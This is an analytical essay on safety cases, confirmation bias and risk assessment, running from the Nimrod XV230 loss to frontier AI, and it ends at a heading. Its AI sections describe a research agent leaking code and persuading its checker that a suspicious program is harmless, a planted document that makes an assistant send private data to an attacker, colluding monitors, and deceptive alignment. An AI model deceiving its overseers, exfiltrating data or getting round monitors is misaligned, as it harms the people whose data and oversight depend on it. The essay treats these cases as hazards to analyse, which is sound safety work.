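Confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe and to discount evidence against it. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson says that people can always find an argument and some evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. If so, a persuasive safety case is very weak evidence that the system is safe.

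Suppose the manager of the petrol depot believes the tank is safe and has to write its safety case. Operators closed the valve in time in 36 of 40 drills. The manager remembers that a trainee was on shift for two of the failures and that the alarm was hard to hear in the other two, and leaves out all four as unrepresentative. The manager then cites 36 successes out of 36 in the safety case, which would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 8%. The full record shows a 10% failure rate, and gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 21%. The manager may be sincere, and a reviewer who sees only the safety case cannot tell that four failures were left out.

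An analyst looking for ways the tank could overflow would probably be most interested in those four drills, because trainees and quiet alarms are both worth recording. Finding a problem is a sign that a hazard analyst has done good work, but it makes the conclusion harder to support for someone writing a safety case. This is a good reason to expect hazard analysts to be more candid, even if they are no more honest than anyone else.

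In *NYTimes*, an email discussion among safety engineers, Leveson (2014) added that reviewers have the same bias as authors. She also doubted that regulators could judge every kind of argument a company might submit. A European regulator had told her that the systems in his industry were too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so he relied on probabilistic risk assessments. She asked how he could tell whether the results were even reasonable, and he had no answer.

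Her question was a good one, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to replace safety cases with risk-assessment techniques. The regulator was relying on a technique's output, and he would have had the same trouble even without a safety case.

### Whether a required process prevents bias

In the same discussion, Leveson claimed that people who must follow a specific process are not subject to confirmation bias, because they do not choose which information to give the regulator. She prefers an approach like MIL-STD-882, an American military safety standard. Under it, the developer writes a safety plan for the customer to approve, then carries out tasks that include hazard analysis.

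She is right that rules can remove some opportunities for bias. If the depot had to report every drill, the manager could not leave out the four failures. California's refinery rules similarly require analysts to use a site's own failure rates where it has them.

However, no rule can specify how hard a team should think. A HAZOP leader can read out "more level", hear somebody mention the alarm and the trip, and move on. The team has followed the process without asking whether the two safeguards share a valve. A team will tend to stop there if it expects to find nothing wrong with a tank that has stood for 30 years.

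Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, made this objection to Leveson directly. He agreed with her about confirmation bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation, since a developer always chooses some of the evidence. In his experience, it was often impossible to tell from a review's immaculate records whether the review had been any good. Leveson replied by restating her claim about following a process, then left the discussion for lack of time.

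A day later, Leveson gave an example that somewhat weakens her claim. She had just studied a new air traffic control standard that many experts on both sides of the Atlantic had produced and checked. The analysis behind it used fault trees and event trees. She called it "dangerously incomplete", said her team had easily found important missing cases, and complained that its probabilities, especially those for human behaviour, had no basis.

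Leveson blamed inadequate methods and argued from the example that companies should not be allowed to choose how to meet a safety goal. STPA would quite possibly have done better, as she might argue. But many experts had checked this analysis and missed its gaps, so the problem she describes in safety cases can also occur in a hazard analysis. All eight HAZOP teams in the separator study also overlooked corrosion, although inattention or habit may explain that better than bias.

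According to Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), Leveson told a workshop that anyone using hazard analysis to prove a system safe is using it wrongly. This is consistent with her view of safety cases, since she doubts that anyone can usefully evaluate a system's safety after designing it. But if a hazard analysis cannot justify accepting the next delivery of petrol, something else must, such as a regulator's rules or the manager's judgement.

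Tracy White, an engineer in the email discussion, had often seen defence contractors argue that a system was safe because they had completed a list of tasks, without explaining why the list was right or sufficient for their project. That argument may be acceptable for a familiar kind of system, as the record of airliner software suggests, but it is much less convincing for a new one.

### The loss of a Nimrod

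The best-known bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and touched a hot-air pipe. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

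The danger long predated the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer had fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

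The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His 2009 review, quoted by Hawkins, called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The open hazards included H73, the risk of a fire from the hot pipe, which an MOD team later rated as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

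In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have served as a fresh warning.

### Whether the argument or the hazard analysis failed

Leveson says in her slides that the Nimrod investigation blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. This overstates what Haddon-Cave found. He also blamed design flaws, years of fuel leaks that people had come to accept, and budget cuts and reorganisation at the MOD. He thought a safety case prepared with proper care would have prevented the accident.

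The failure began in the hazard analysis, before the argument was made. The danger had been identified and listed as H73, but BAE Systems did not assess it properly and the MOD team then gave it the wrong rating. If the regulations had required only a hazard analysis, the same companies could have submitted the same unfinished list.

The argument failed too, because people concluded that the aircraft was safe without checking whether the hazard analysis supported this. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) passes on Tim Kelly's warning about diagrams that claim all identified hazards are under control and simply refer the reader to the hazard log. Anyone who counted the open hazards in the Nimrod's log could have seen that such a claim was false. An explicit argument can make that check easier, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

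Leveson's concern about bias fits the evidence. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and he thought this had turned the safety case into paperwork. But the assumption came from the aircraft's history, not from the safety case's format. People who held it were already responsible for finding and assessing hazards.

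Haddon-Cave listed 12 shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Ten of them, such as excessive length, outsourcing and a lack of input from operators, could just as easily spoil a HAZOP. The other two are closely tied to arguing for safety. Safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling, he wrote, because they argued that equipment was safe instead of examining how it might not be, and those written only for compliance tended to give the customer the answer it wanted. These two may have mattered more than the rest, but correcting them would not have completed the Nimrod's hazard log.

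### The risk case

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he later called "invaluable" if people use them properly, but rename them "risk cases" to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. A risk case would be short and easy to understand, and its cost would be proportionate to the risk. The armed services or their regulator would write it, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

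The MOD responded in December 2009, and in 2012 MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* assessed what had changed:

| Recommendation | MOD's response in 2009 | Position in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Rename safety cases "risk cases" | Rejected | Name unchanged |
| Write them in-house, not in industry | Agreed in principle, but manufacturers would still supply the initial design safety case | New rules made military duty holders the owners of safety cases for aircraft in service |
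| Give operators and maintainers a major role | Accepted | Increasingly involved, but practice was still developing |
| Slim them down | Agreed in principle | The panel did not examine in detail whether this had happened |

The MOD kept the term "safety case" on the grounds that "name changes will add confusion". People across defence and civil industry already understood the term, and the MOD thought it could achieve the same purpose without changing it. For aviation, it accepted Haddon-Cave's definition of a risk case, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", but continued to call the document a safety case.

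The MOD was probably right that the name was the least important part. Under that definition, the author still has to confirm something favourable, and an author who wants to keep the aircraft flying has much the same reason to overlook H73. Haddon-Cave shared a more useful suggestion from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, who wanted the document to argue that the risks are controlled and also to indicate where people still need to act. An author could then report an unsolved problem without failing at the task.

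The creation of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010 was a larger change. It regulates military aviation and audits the people responsible for each aircraft's safety. The Nimrod's safety case had no independent reviewer who was willing to read it.

### Challenge by regulators

Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem. He says that is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator, and he complains that Leveson pays too little attention to that challenge. He calls the Nimrod's safety case a seriously flawed model, and so a poor guide to how a mature regime works.

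HSE's inspectors raised hundreds of serious concerns in the first years of the British regime, which is good evidence that reviewers can really challenge a safety case. Reviewers who only looked for confirmation would not have raised so many.

Leveson would reply that few countries can afford this. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 staff on audits and compliance for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She expected an American safety-case regime to lack adequate oversight, and thought prescriptive rules needed fewer people.

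Leveson's point about staffing is a strong objection to copying the British regime without funding it, but a weaker argument for relying on hazard analysis. An inspector can check quite quickly whether a tank complies with a rule that its trip must have its own valve. Checking whether a HAZOP team has missed something takes about as much time and expertise as checking a safety case, and the inspectors who audited Chevron's refinery before the 2012 fire had too little of both. The staffing problem therefore favours detailed design rules, which only work where regulators know the technology well enough to write them.

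Some regulators combine specific rules with broader goals. Wilkinson notes that Lord Cullen recommended this mixture after Piper Alpha, and that Britain and Australia adopted it.

### Looking for danger while writing the argument

Hawkins agrees with much of the criticism and thinks a good safety case must also explain why a system may be unsafe. Hawkins proposes that the safety case's author look for challenges at every level of the argument before going further. The author should test the top claim that the system is safe and be prepared to find it false.

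Hawkins also separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. For the tank, the claim that the trip stops an overflow would belong to the risk argument, and the training of the person who tested the trip to a confidence argument. Mixing the two produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose sight of the main dangers, a fault Haddon-Cave had complained of.

The method should help with carelessness, but it is less clear that it would help with bias, because the person who wrote a claim also has to challenge it. The manager who left out four failed drills might sincerely look for challenges and still not think of the drills. Hawkins does not compare the method with ordinary practice.

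Another contributor to *NYTimes* wanted every safety case reviewed by people with no interest in defending it, and said it would be better still to turn the document into an argument that the system is unsafe. This is close to the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed. As in hazard analysis, finding a problem counts as success, but critics also get a definite argument to attack, which a bare hazard list does not provide. A separate team with this job seems the most likely of the proposed remedies to work, although it would cost more than asking the author to be careful.

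### How much evidence there is

Leveson says that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect. This is an expert's opinion of the cases she happened to read, and she does not say how many hazard analyses she would also judge incorrect. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Even if this is right, hazard analysis may have the same bias, and the bias may be too small to hide a serious danger.

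In interviews by Diemert and colleagues, one team said it found many new problems when it first searched for defeaters. This is indirect evidence that writing its earlier safety cases had not led the team to look hard enough, as Leveson would expect. It also suggests that teams can correct much of this problem by searching for defeaters, without giving up the safety case.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases, but in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* they call the objection about confirmation bias credible and describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. They point out that nobody has established the value of most other safety activities either, because the effects are so hard to measure. For them, the question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

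This is a fair reply to anyone who treats hazard analysis as the proven option. But it is also convenient for people who develop safety-case methods, and it does not justify the extra cost of a safety case. A company that already does hazard analysis needs a reason to think that adding a safety argument is a better use of its money than, say, a second hazard analysis by a different team.

An experiment could test the claim about bias more directly. Researchers could take a design with known flaws, ask some teams to write a safety case for it and others to do a hazard analysis in the same time, and count the flaws each team reported. They could also give some reviewers the safety cases and others the hazard analyses, and see which group noticed more omissions. The Stuttgart experiment on STPA, FMEA and fault trees showed that small trials like this are practical with students. Results from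 students might not apply to engineers whose employer wants the plant to open, and that pressure is a large part of the critics' concern.

### A similar objection in AI safety

In early 2025 an AI safety researcher made a related argument about the most capable AI systems. If AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work arrived within four years, the researcher estimated a less than 20% chance that companies would manage to write safety cases limiting each company's total existential risk to about 0.25%. Existential risk here means the chance of causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The researcher expected companies to go ahead without such safety cases, because a company that paused alone would fall behind its competitors.

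The researcher thinks risk analysis is often the better frame for technical work if development will continue whatever the document concludes. People would then try to estimate the danger, find out which safeguards reduce it most, and produce evidence of danger that outsiders can understand. The researcher worried that some people were designing tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but would change nobody's behaviour if they were bad.

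A test can easily be lopsided in this way. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage its developer's work, and their test passes 30% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones. A pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 4%, while a failure raises it only to about 25%. The test is valuable to somebody writing a safety case, but a failure, which is three times as likely as a pass, would hardly persuade anyone to stop.

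This objection depends on what happens when a safety case fails. HSE can keep an offshore platform from operating, so the owner has to fix the problem or give up the oil. The researcher accepts that strong regulation of AI could weaken the objection, and that a company might reasonably use safety cases to direct its own safety work. Without a regulator of that kind, openly estimating the risk at 5% is more useful than trying and failing to show that it is below 0.25%.

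Risk analysis doesn't require a company's staff to reach a fixed conclusion, but they can still look for reasons to lower a risk estimate, just as they can look for reasons to call a model safe. A company that publishes an estimate of 5% would usually prefer it to be 1%, so outsiders will still need to see how the staff arrived at the number.

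## Risk-assessment techniques applied to frontier AI

An AI company that puts its risk at 5% has to get the figure from somewhere. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for techniques that AI companies could borrow from other industries. They started from the IEC standard, added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and recommended ten:

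| Strength of recommendation | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Risk taxonomies, which sort risks into categories; the Delphi technique; risk matrices |
| Recommended | Scenario analysis; fishbone diagrams; causal mapping; bow-ties |
| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how one event would change the odds of others; STPA; checklists |

They left out techniques first developed for hardware reliability. They also thought that fault trees and event trees might be too simple alone, because an AI catastrophe could involve politics, economics and many interacting events. They warned that even all ten techniques would not be enough, and said companies should also test their models for dangerous abilities.

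Parts of Koessler and Schuett's list look odd now. They strongly recommended risk matrices for comparing risks and setting priorities, although Cox had proved 15 years earlier that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Since 2023, researchers have tried STPA, which the review only encouraged, and have returned to fault trees and event trees.

### STPA on an AI research assistant

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius applied STPA to an imaginary company that built an AI agent and uses it for internal research. The agent can write code, run experiments and browse the web. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, and the company wants to be sure that the agent does not send secret code to outsiders. Mylius took this scenario from a sketch of a safety case published by other researchers.

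Mylius took one hazard from a list of 18, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, and asked when each command in the system could be unsafe. For example, an order to shut the agent down could come too late. In his scenario, staff notice an attempt to steal code, but the company is under pressure to finish important research, and the security team lacks the authority to insist on a shutdown. The agent keeps running under closer watch, and the code is leaked.

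In another scenario, the agent persuades the person who checks its work that a suspicious program is harmless. This requires both a human weakness and a technical weakness that lets the agent show the checker persuasive text. A third scenario begins when an ordinary software bug stops the company from resetting the agent's memory between tasks, and nobody has a way to notice.

An analyst who looked only for broken parts would find the bug and probably miss the other two causes. The original safety case had not spelled out these causes, but it was only a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. No second team analysed the same agent by another method, so the exercise shows that STPA can be used on such a system, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

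The results would help someone write a safety case. Mylius suggests building the argument directly from them, so that each claim about preventing a loss rests on claims about its hazards, then on the unsafe commands behind each hazard, and finally on the safeguards against each scenario. If the company later changes the agent's access to the web, the safety case's author can see which claims to recheck. But the analysis doesn't show how often managers would overrule the security team.

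### Probabilistic risk assessment for a whole AI system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) also try to estimate likelihoods in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Their assessor considers four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its domain knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as it could plausibly be and the others stayed the same. This is meant to keep assessors from considering only the few dangers that everybody already discusses.

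The assessor then traces paths from the system to the harm, working forwards as in an event tree and backwards as in a fault tree. In one path, an attacker plants a document containing a hidden instruction among the files that an AI assistant consults. The assistant later retrieves the document, follows the instruction and sends private data to the attacker. The assessor records the evidence and assumptions behind each step, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

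Because there is so little data, the assessor chooses broad bands instead of exact probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculation that multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. With invented figures of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the result is 1 in 2,000. But if each figure could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, the result could lie anywhere in a thousandfold band. Such bands reflect the uncertainty honestly, but the company may not learn whether its risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

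Wisakanto and colleagues accept this trade-off and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" over a precise answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for finding neglected dangers, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to release a model next week.

### Expert estimates in place of failure records

An analyst who has no failure records can ask experts instead. In the Delphi technique, the organisers ask each expert separately for an estimate and their reasons. They then send everybody an anonymous summary and ask again, for two or more rounds. The anonymity makes it harder for a senior or very confident expert to sway the others.

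SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses a variant of Delphi called IDEA. The experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group and then revise them individually. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically, without pressing for agreement. The group discussion reduces anonymity compared with Delphi, but it lets the experts clear up misunderstandings.

SaferAI first tried this on a single step of a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create malware successfully for an attack on a large company. They told the experts that professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. They then showed the experts five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a standard test of AI models. The easiest had taken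 the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its AI model could solve that puzzle but none of the harder ones.

The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. But they disagreed widely, and only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question. Two experts misread the question even though the workshop had set aside time for discussion, and the organisers left them out after conversations confirmed the mistake. Everyone had started from the same 25%, which may have kept the answers closer together.

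Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert would object to bad estimates. They secretly replaced three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons for them, with false ones, then sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert to review. The expert objected to all three false estimates. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and spotting planted errors does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

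### Linking the estimates in a Bayesian network

After estimating the probability of each step, analysts have to combine the estimates. Suppose a gang has to complete three steps to take over a company's computers: get into the network, run its own software there and gain an administrator's rights. Half of all companies have weak defences, and the gang succeeds at each step 90% of the time. The other half have strong defences, and the gang succeeds at each step 30% of the time. On average, each step succeeds 60% of the time, and multiplying the three averages gives 22%.

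The right answer is 38%. A gang that has got into a network has probably found a company with weak defences, so its chance at the second step is 75%, not 60%. If it succeeds again, its chance at the third step is 84%. Multiplying 0.6, 0.75 and 0.84 gives 0.38. The first calculation wrongly treats the steps as independent, which is the same mistake as treating the petrol tank's alarm and trip as independent when one calibration error can disable both.

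A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows such links. Each uncertain event or quantity has its own node, and arrows run to it from whatever affects it. The analyst gives each node probabilities for every combination of states of the things that affect it. Here, arrows would run from the strength of the defences to all three steps. The analyst can also reason backwards, for instance to find that if the gang has entered a company's network, there is a 75% chance that the company's defences are weak.

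### A model of ransomware attacks

SaferAI went on to build networks for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe the results. One of the nine models covers ransomware gangs that attack small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand money. The researchers first estimated each step as it would be without useful help from AI, using published data and an expert's review. Here are three of the steps:

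| Step | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Running malicious software | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Gaining an administrator's rights | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.0125 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

A gang that makes 200 attempts a year would complete all three steps about 42 times on the most likely figures, two or three times on the low figures, and 146 times on the high ones. The high result is nearly 60 times the low one.

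All three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Analysts allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each step from its range, multiplies the values and repeats the process thousands of times. If the three errors are unrelated, about 90% of the results should fall between roughly 4% and 50%. The range will be wider if the errors share a cause, such as a mistaken view of how well small companies defend themselves. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together.

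Six further steps reduce the most likely chance of a successful attack to 6.4%. The researchers assumed 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, which gives total damage of about $102 million a year. Some of these inputs are little more than educated guesses. The researchers chose 200 attempts after weighing three calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400. The 400 came from assuming that a gang needs about one paid ransom a month to stay motivated, that 10% of attacks succeed and that 30% of victims pay. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, the same reasoning would give 625 attempts, above the researchers' upper limit of 500.

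The researchers next had to estimate how much AI would change each figure. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Ransomware alone required 50 estimates from each expert, and such a study can take weeks or months. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts. They also had it make the ransomware estimates, to compare its answers with the human ones.

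The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total damage by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

Even the simulated experts' estimates of the yearly damage from these gangs ranged widely, from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion with the best AI models of October 2025. With a model that had mastered both of the study's hacking benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The second range is probably the better guide to today's models, which shows how quickly such estimates go out of date.

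The estimated effect of AI on the three steps in the table is small compared with this uncertainty. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely figures for October 2025 gives a 31% chance of completing all three, up from 21% without AI. Both are well inside the 4% to 50% range for attacks without AI. The increase could still be more reliable than either figure, because an error about companies' defences would affect both in much the same way. Murray and colleagues similarly advise using the numbers for comparisons rather than basing decisions on their exact values.

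Some of the comparisons are doubtful too. In the model, AI reduced the damage from two of the nine kinds of attack. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they had also given narrower ranges than the original estimates. These left out some of the rare, very costly attacks, which by itself lowered the average. A reader who saw only the final chart might conclude that AI makes government espionage less dangerous.

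The risk models are more convincing as a guide to which risks to examine. Across the nine kinds of attack, AI raised the risk in different ways, sometimes by increasing the number of attackers and sometimes by making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. A company that tests only whether its AI model can write malware would miss some of these effects. The simulated experts expected October 2025 AI models to increase risk most in phishing by amateurs, because those models could already write convincing personal emails.

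### Which of the old assumptions still hold

Fault trees and similar techniques work well for a petrol tank partly because engineers know what the tank is for and how many times a year operators fill it. Developers lack this kind of knowledge about a general-purpose AI model, because users may ask it for a poem, a tax return or a computer virus, and may connect it to tools the developer has never seen. A company can regain some certainty by assessing one particular use, such as the research agent in the STPA example, but that assessment will not cover the public's use of the same model.

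Engineers can also divide a tank's safety system into sensors, valves and operators, and find a failure rate for each. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can yet divide a modern AI model into parts in this way. The system around the model is easier to divide, because its filters, monitors, access controls and human checkers are separate parts that a company can test. Fault trees and bow-ties seem most likely to be useful for this surrounding system.

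A valve that failed once in 100 tests last year will probably fail about as often this year, but an AI model's behaviour can change when its developer retrains it or when users find a new way to prompt it. Tests also tend to understate what a model can do, because a tester who fails to get it to write working malware may not have found the right approach. Even 300 failed attempts would be little evidence about an approach that nobody had tried.

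Safeguards for AI may be less independent than they look. Some companies might use one copy of a model to check the work of another, and both copies could have the same blind spots or even cooperate. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss 1 dangerous action in 400. If a fifth of each monitor's misses are shared with the other, they will both miss at least 1 in 100. This is the same problem as the calibration error, and a fault tree can include it if there is evidence for the size of the overlap.

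The hardest assumption to replace is that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. Unlike petrol behind a closed valve, a criminal looks for a way around a safeguard, and an AI model with goals of its own might too. If a filter fails once in 1,000 random attempts, a criminal who makes 5,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance of getting through at least once. The criminal can then repeat whatever worked and tell others about it, so the original failure rate is no longer a good guide to how often later attempts will succeed.

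Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that attackers can use all of the AI model's capabilities, so their estimates leave out its safeguards. This is cautious, but it means that a company cannot use their risk model as it stands to find out how much a better filter would reduce the risk, although the researchers say they could add this. They also leave out any improvement in companies' own defences, which could make their estimates too high.

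### What carries over from other industries

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue that AI companies should take more from established safety engineering. They accept that the tests AI researchers have proposed could be an important part of judging whether a model is safe. But they say a safety case must also rest on identifying hazards, deciding how to control them, setting an acceptable level of risk, and monitoring the system from the start of development until it is retired.

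Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the work on safety cases for AI begins when the model is already finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing too alarming and argues that it is safe to release. They say an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during testing. They also point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in other industries. If the researchers leave out the risk assessment that supports safety cases in those industries, that record is weak evidence that safety cases will work for AI.

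This argument seems right, and it does not depend on precise numbers. A company could use STPA while designing its research agent and discover that the security team cannot order a shutdown. It could then give the team that authority before switching the agent on, without estimating how often managers would have interfered.

### Whether safety cases need less understanding

A commenter in the online discussion suggested that safety cases appeal to AI researchers because they require less understanding of the system than other techniques do. This is partly true. An analyst would have to know how an AI model's parts fail to draw a fault tree for it, but someone writing a safety case can use the model's poor results on hacking tests to argue that it cannot help criminals write malware, without explaining how it works inside.

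Whoever writes the safety case has to show that the tests were hard enough and that the testers tried as hard as a criminal would. If nobody knows, the writer can say so in the safety case. Reviewers will then see the gap, but the evidence will still be missing.

Risk models can also express uncertainty. A range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion does so fairly clearly, and may be more useful than a sentence about "remaining uncertainty" because it shows how much the uncertainty matters.

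Wisakanto and colleagues worry that authors will choose a conveniently narrow setting for their safety case and ignore the dangers outside it. This is a fair criticism, but risk modellers face the same temptation. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow their attack scenarios to make the estimates more accurate, and they acknowledge that covering much more of the total risk from cyberattacks would take many more models.

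If a regulator decided to tolerate up to $500 million a year in damage from the ransomware gangs in the example, neither the model nor a safety case that relied on it could show that the limit would be met, because the simulated experts' range extends far above and below it. Better records of failed attacks would help, as would trials that compare people's success at hacking with and without AI. Murray and colleagues want such trials, but warn that they are expensive and that nobody could realistically run one with government spies.

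## Safety cases and risk reports at AI companies

No AI company can yet calculate the risk from its models well enough to compare it with a limit, but every company has to decide whether to train and release its next model. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases for these decisions. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which describe the risks its models pose and the evidence about them. These reports need not conclude that the models are safe.

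### The proposals of 2024

Two papers did most to bring safety cases into AI. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do great harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. They used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

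Later that year Marie Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, set out how companies and governments could use such arguments. They took their definition of a safety case from the British Ministry of Defence.

Inability is the easiest of the four arguments to make, because a developer can support it by showing that a model does poorly on tests of dangerous skills. The British government's AI Security Institute helped produce a template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. But the argument holds only while the model lacks the relevant skills, and AI models have been improving quickly.

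### The criticism from York

Safety engineers at York think AI researchers have borrowed the argument from safety cases but left out most of the work that should come before it. Feakins and colleagues object that this work starts too late, and they also criticize how some of the arguments are built. For example, the cyberattack template offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim.

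They also object to how researchers define hazards. Suppose a developer has accidentally trained a model to pursue the wrong goal. If only catastrophes count as hazards, it is unclear whether the wrong goal is one from the start or only once somebody can foresee billions of dollars in damage. A chemical engineer would list it as a hazard from the start and then assess how bad it could get.

Their own example is a safety argument with two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding other goals. The other is a model's ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In outline, the argument looks like this:

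- The AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact
  - The developer controls deceptive alignment
    - Evidence from development, deployment and the period after deployment
  - The developer controls the model's ability to help with weapons
    - Evidence from the same three stages

The weapons branch shows how the risk assessment is meant to inform the argument. A model can provide information about weapons because its training data mention them, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove every mention. The developer uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. This sometimes fails, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk and side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

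This is better than testing a finished model and finding nothing alarming, because a reviewer can ask what the developer did at each stage. But the example doesn't include the hazard identification that the York researchers say is missing elsewhere. They took both events from existing AI safety research instead of finding them with a method such as STPA, and they say there are many other such events. The evidence also comes from published research on safety methods in general. The developer of a real model would have to show that the methods had worked on that model.

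Their treatment of extreme risks is less convincing. They note that if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it is an infinite risk. ALARP does not ease this problem, although they suggest it does. No finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so a developer could never justify rejecting a safety measure. Anyone applying ALARP to extinction has to give extinction a finite weight first, and people's choices of weight will differ by a very large factor.

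Feakins and colleagues also criticise Clymer's group for suggesting that regulators read "risk cases" alongside safety cases, since the Ministry of Defence had rejected risk cases. This seems to be a misunderstanding. The ministry rejected "risk case" as a new name for the safety case, whereas Clymer's group wanted a second document arguing that the system is dangerous, much like Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase.

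### Putting a confidence level on the argument

Developers usually make the top claim that a model is safe enough without saying how sure they are. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to justify any particular number, but trying to produce one revealed ways to improve the argument.

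The estimates for the claims at the bottom of the argument came from a Delphi exercise in which language models played all the experts. Somebody else can run the same exercise and read every reason given, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. They could still be inaccurate, because copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

Barrett and colleagues also suggested a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. This may be more useful than the confidence figures, since a company with two weeks before a release cannot investigate every defeater.

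### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

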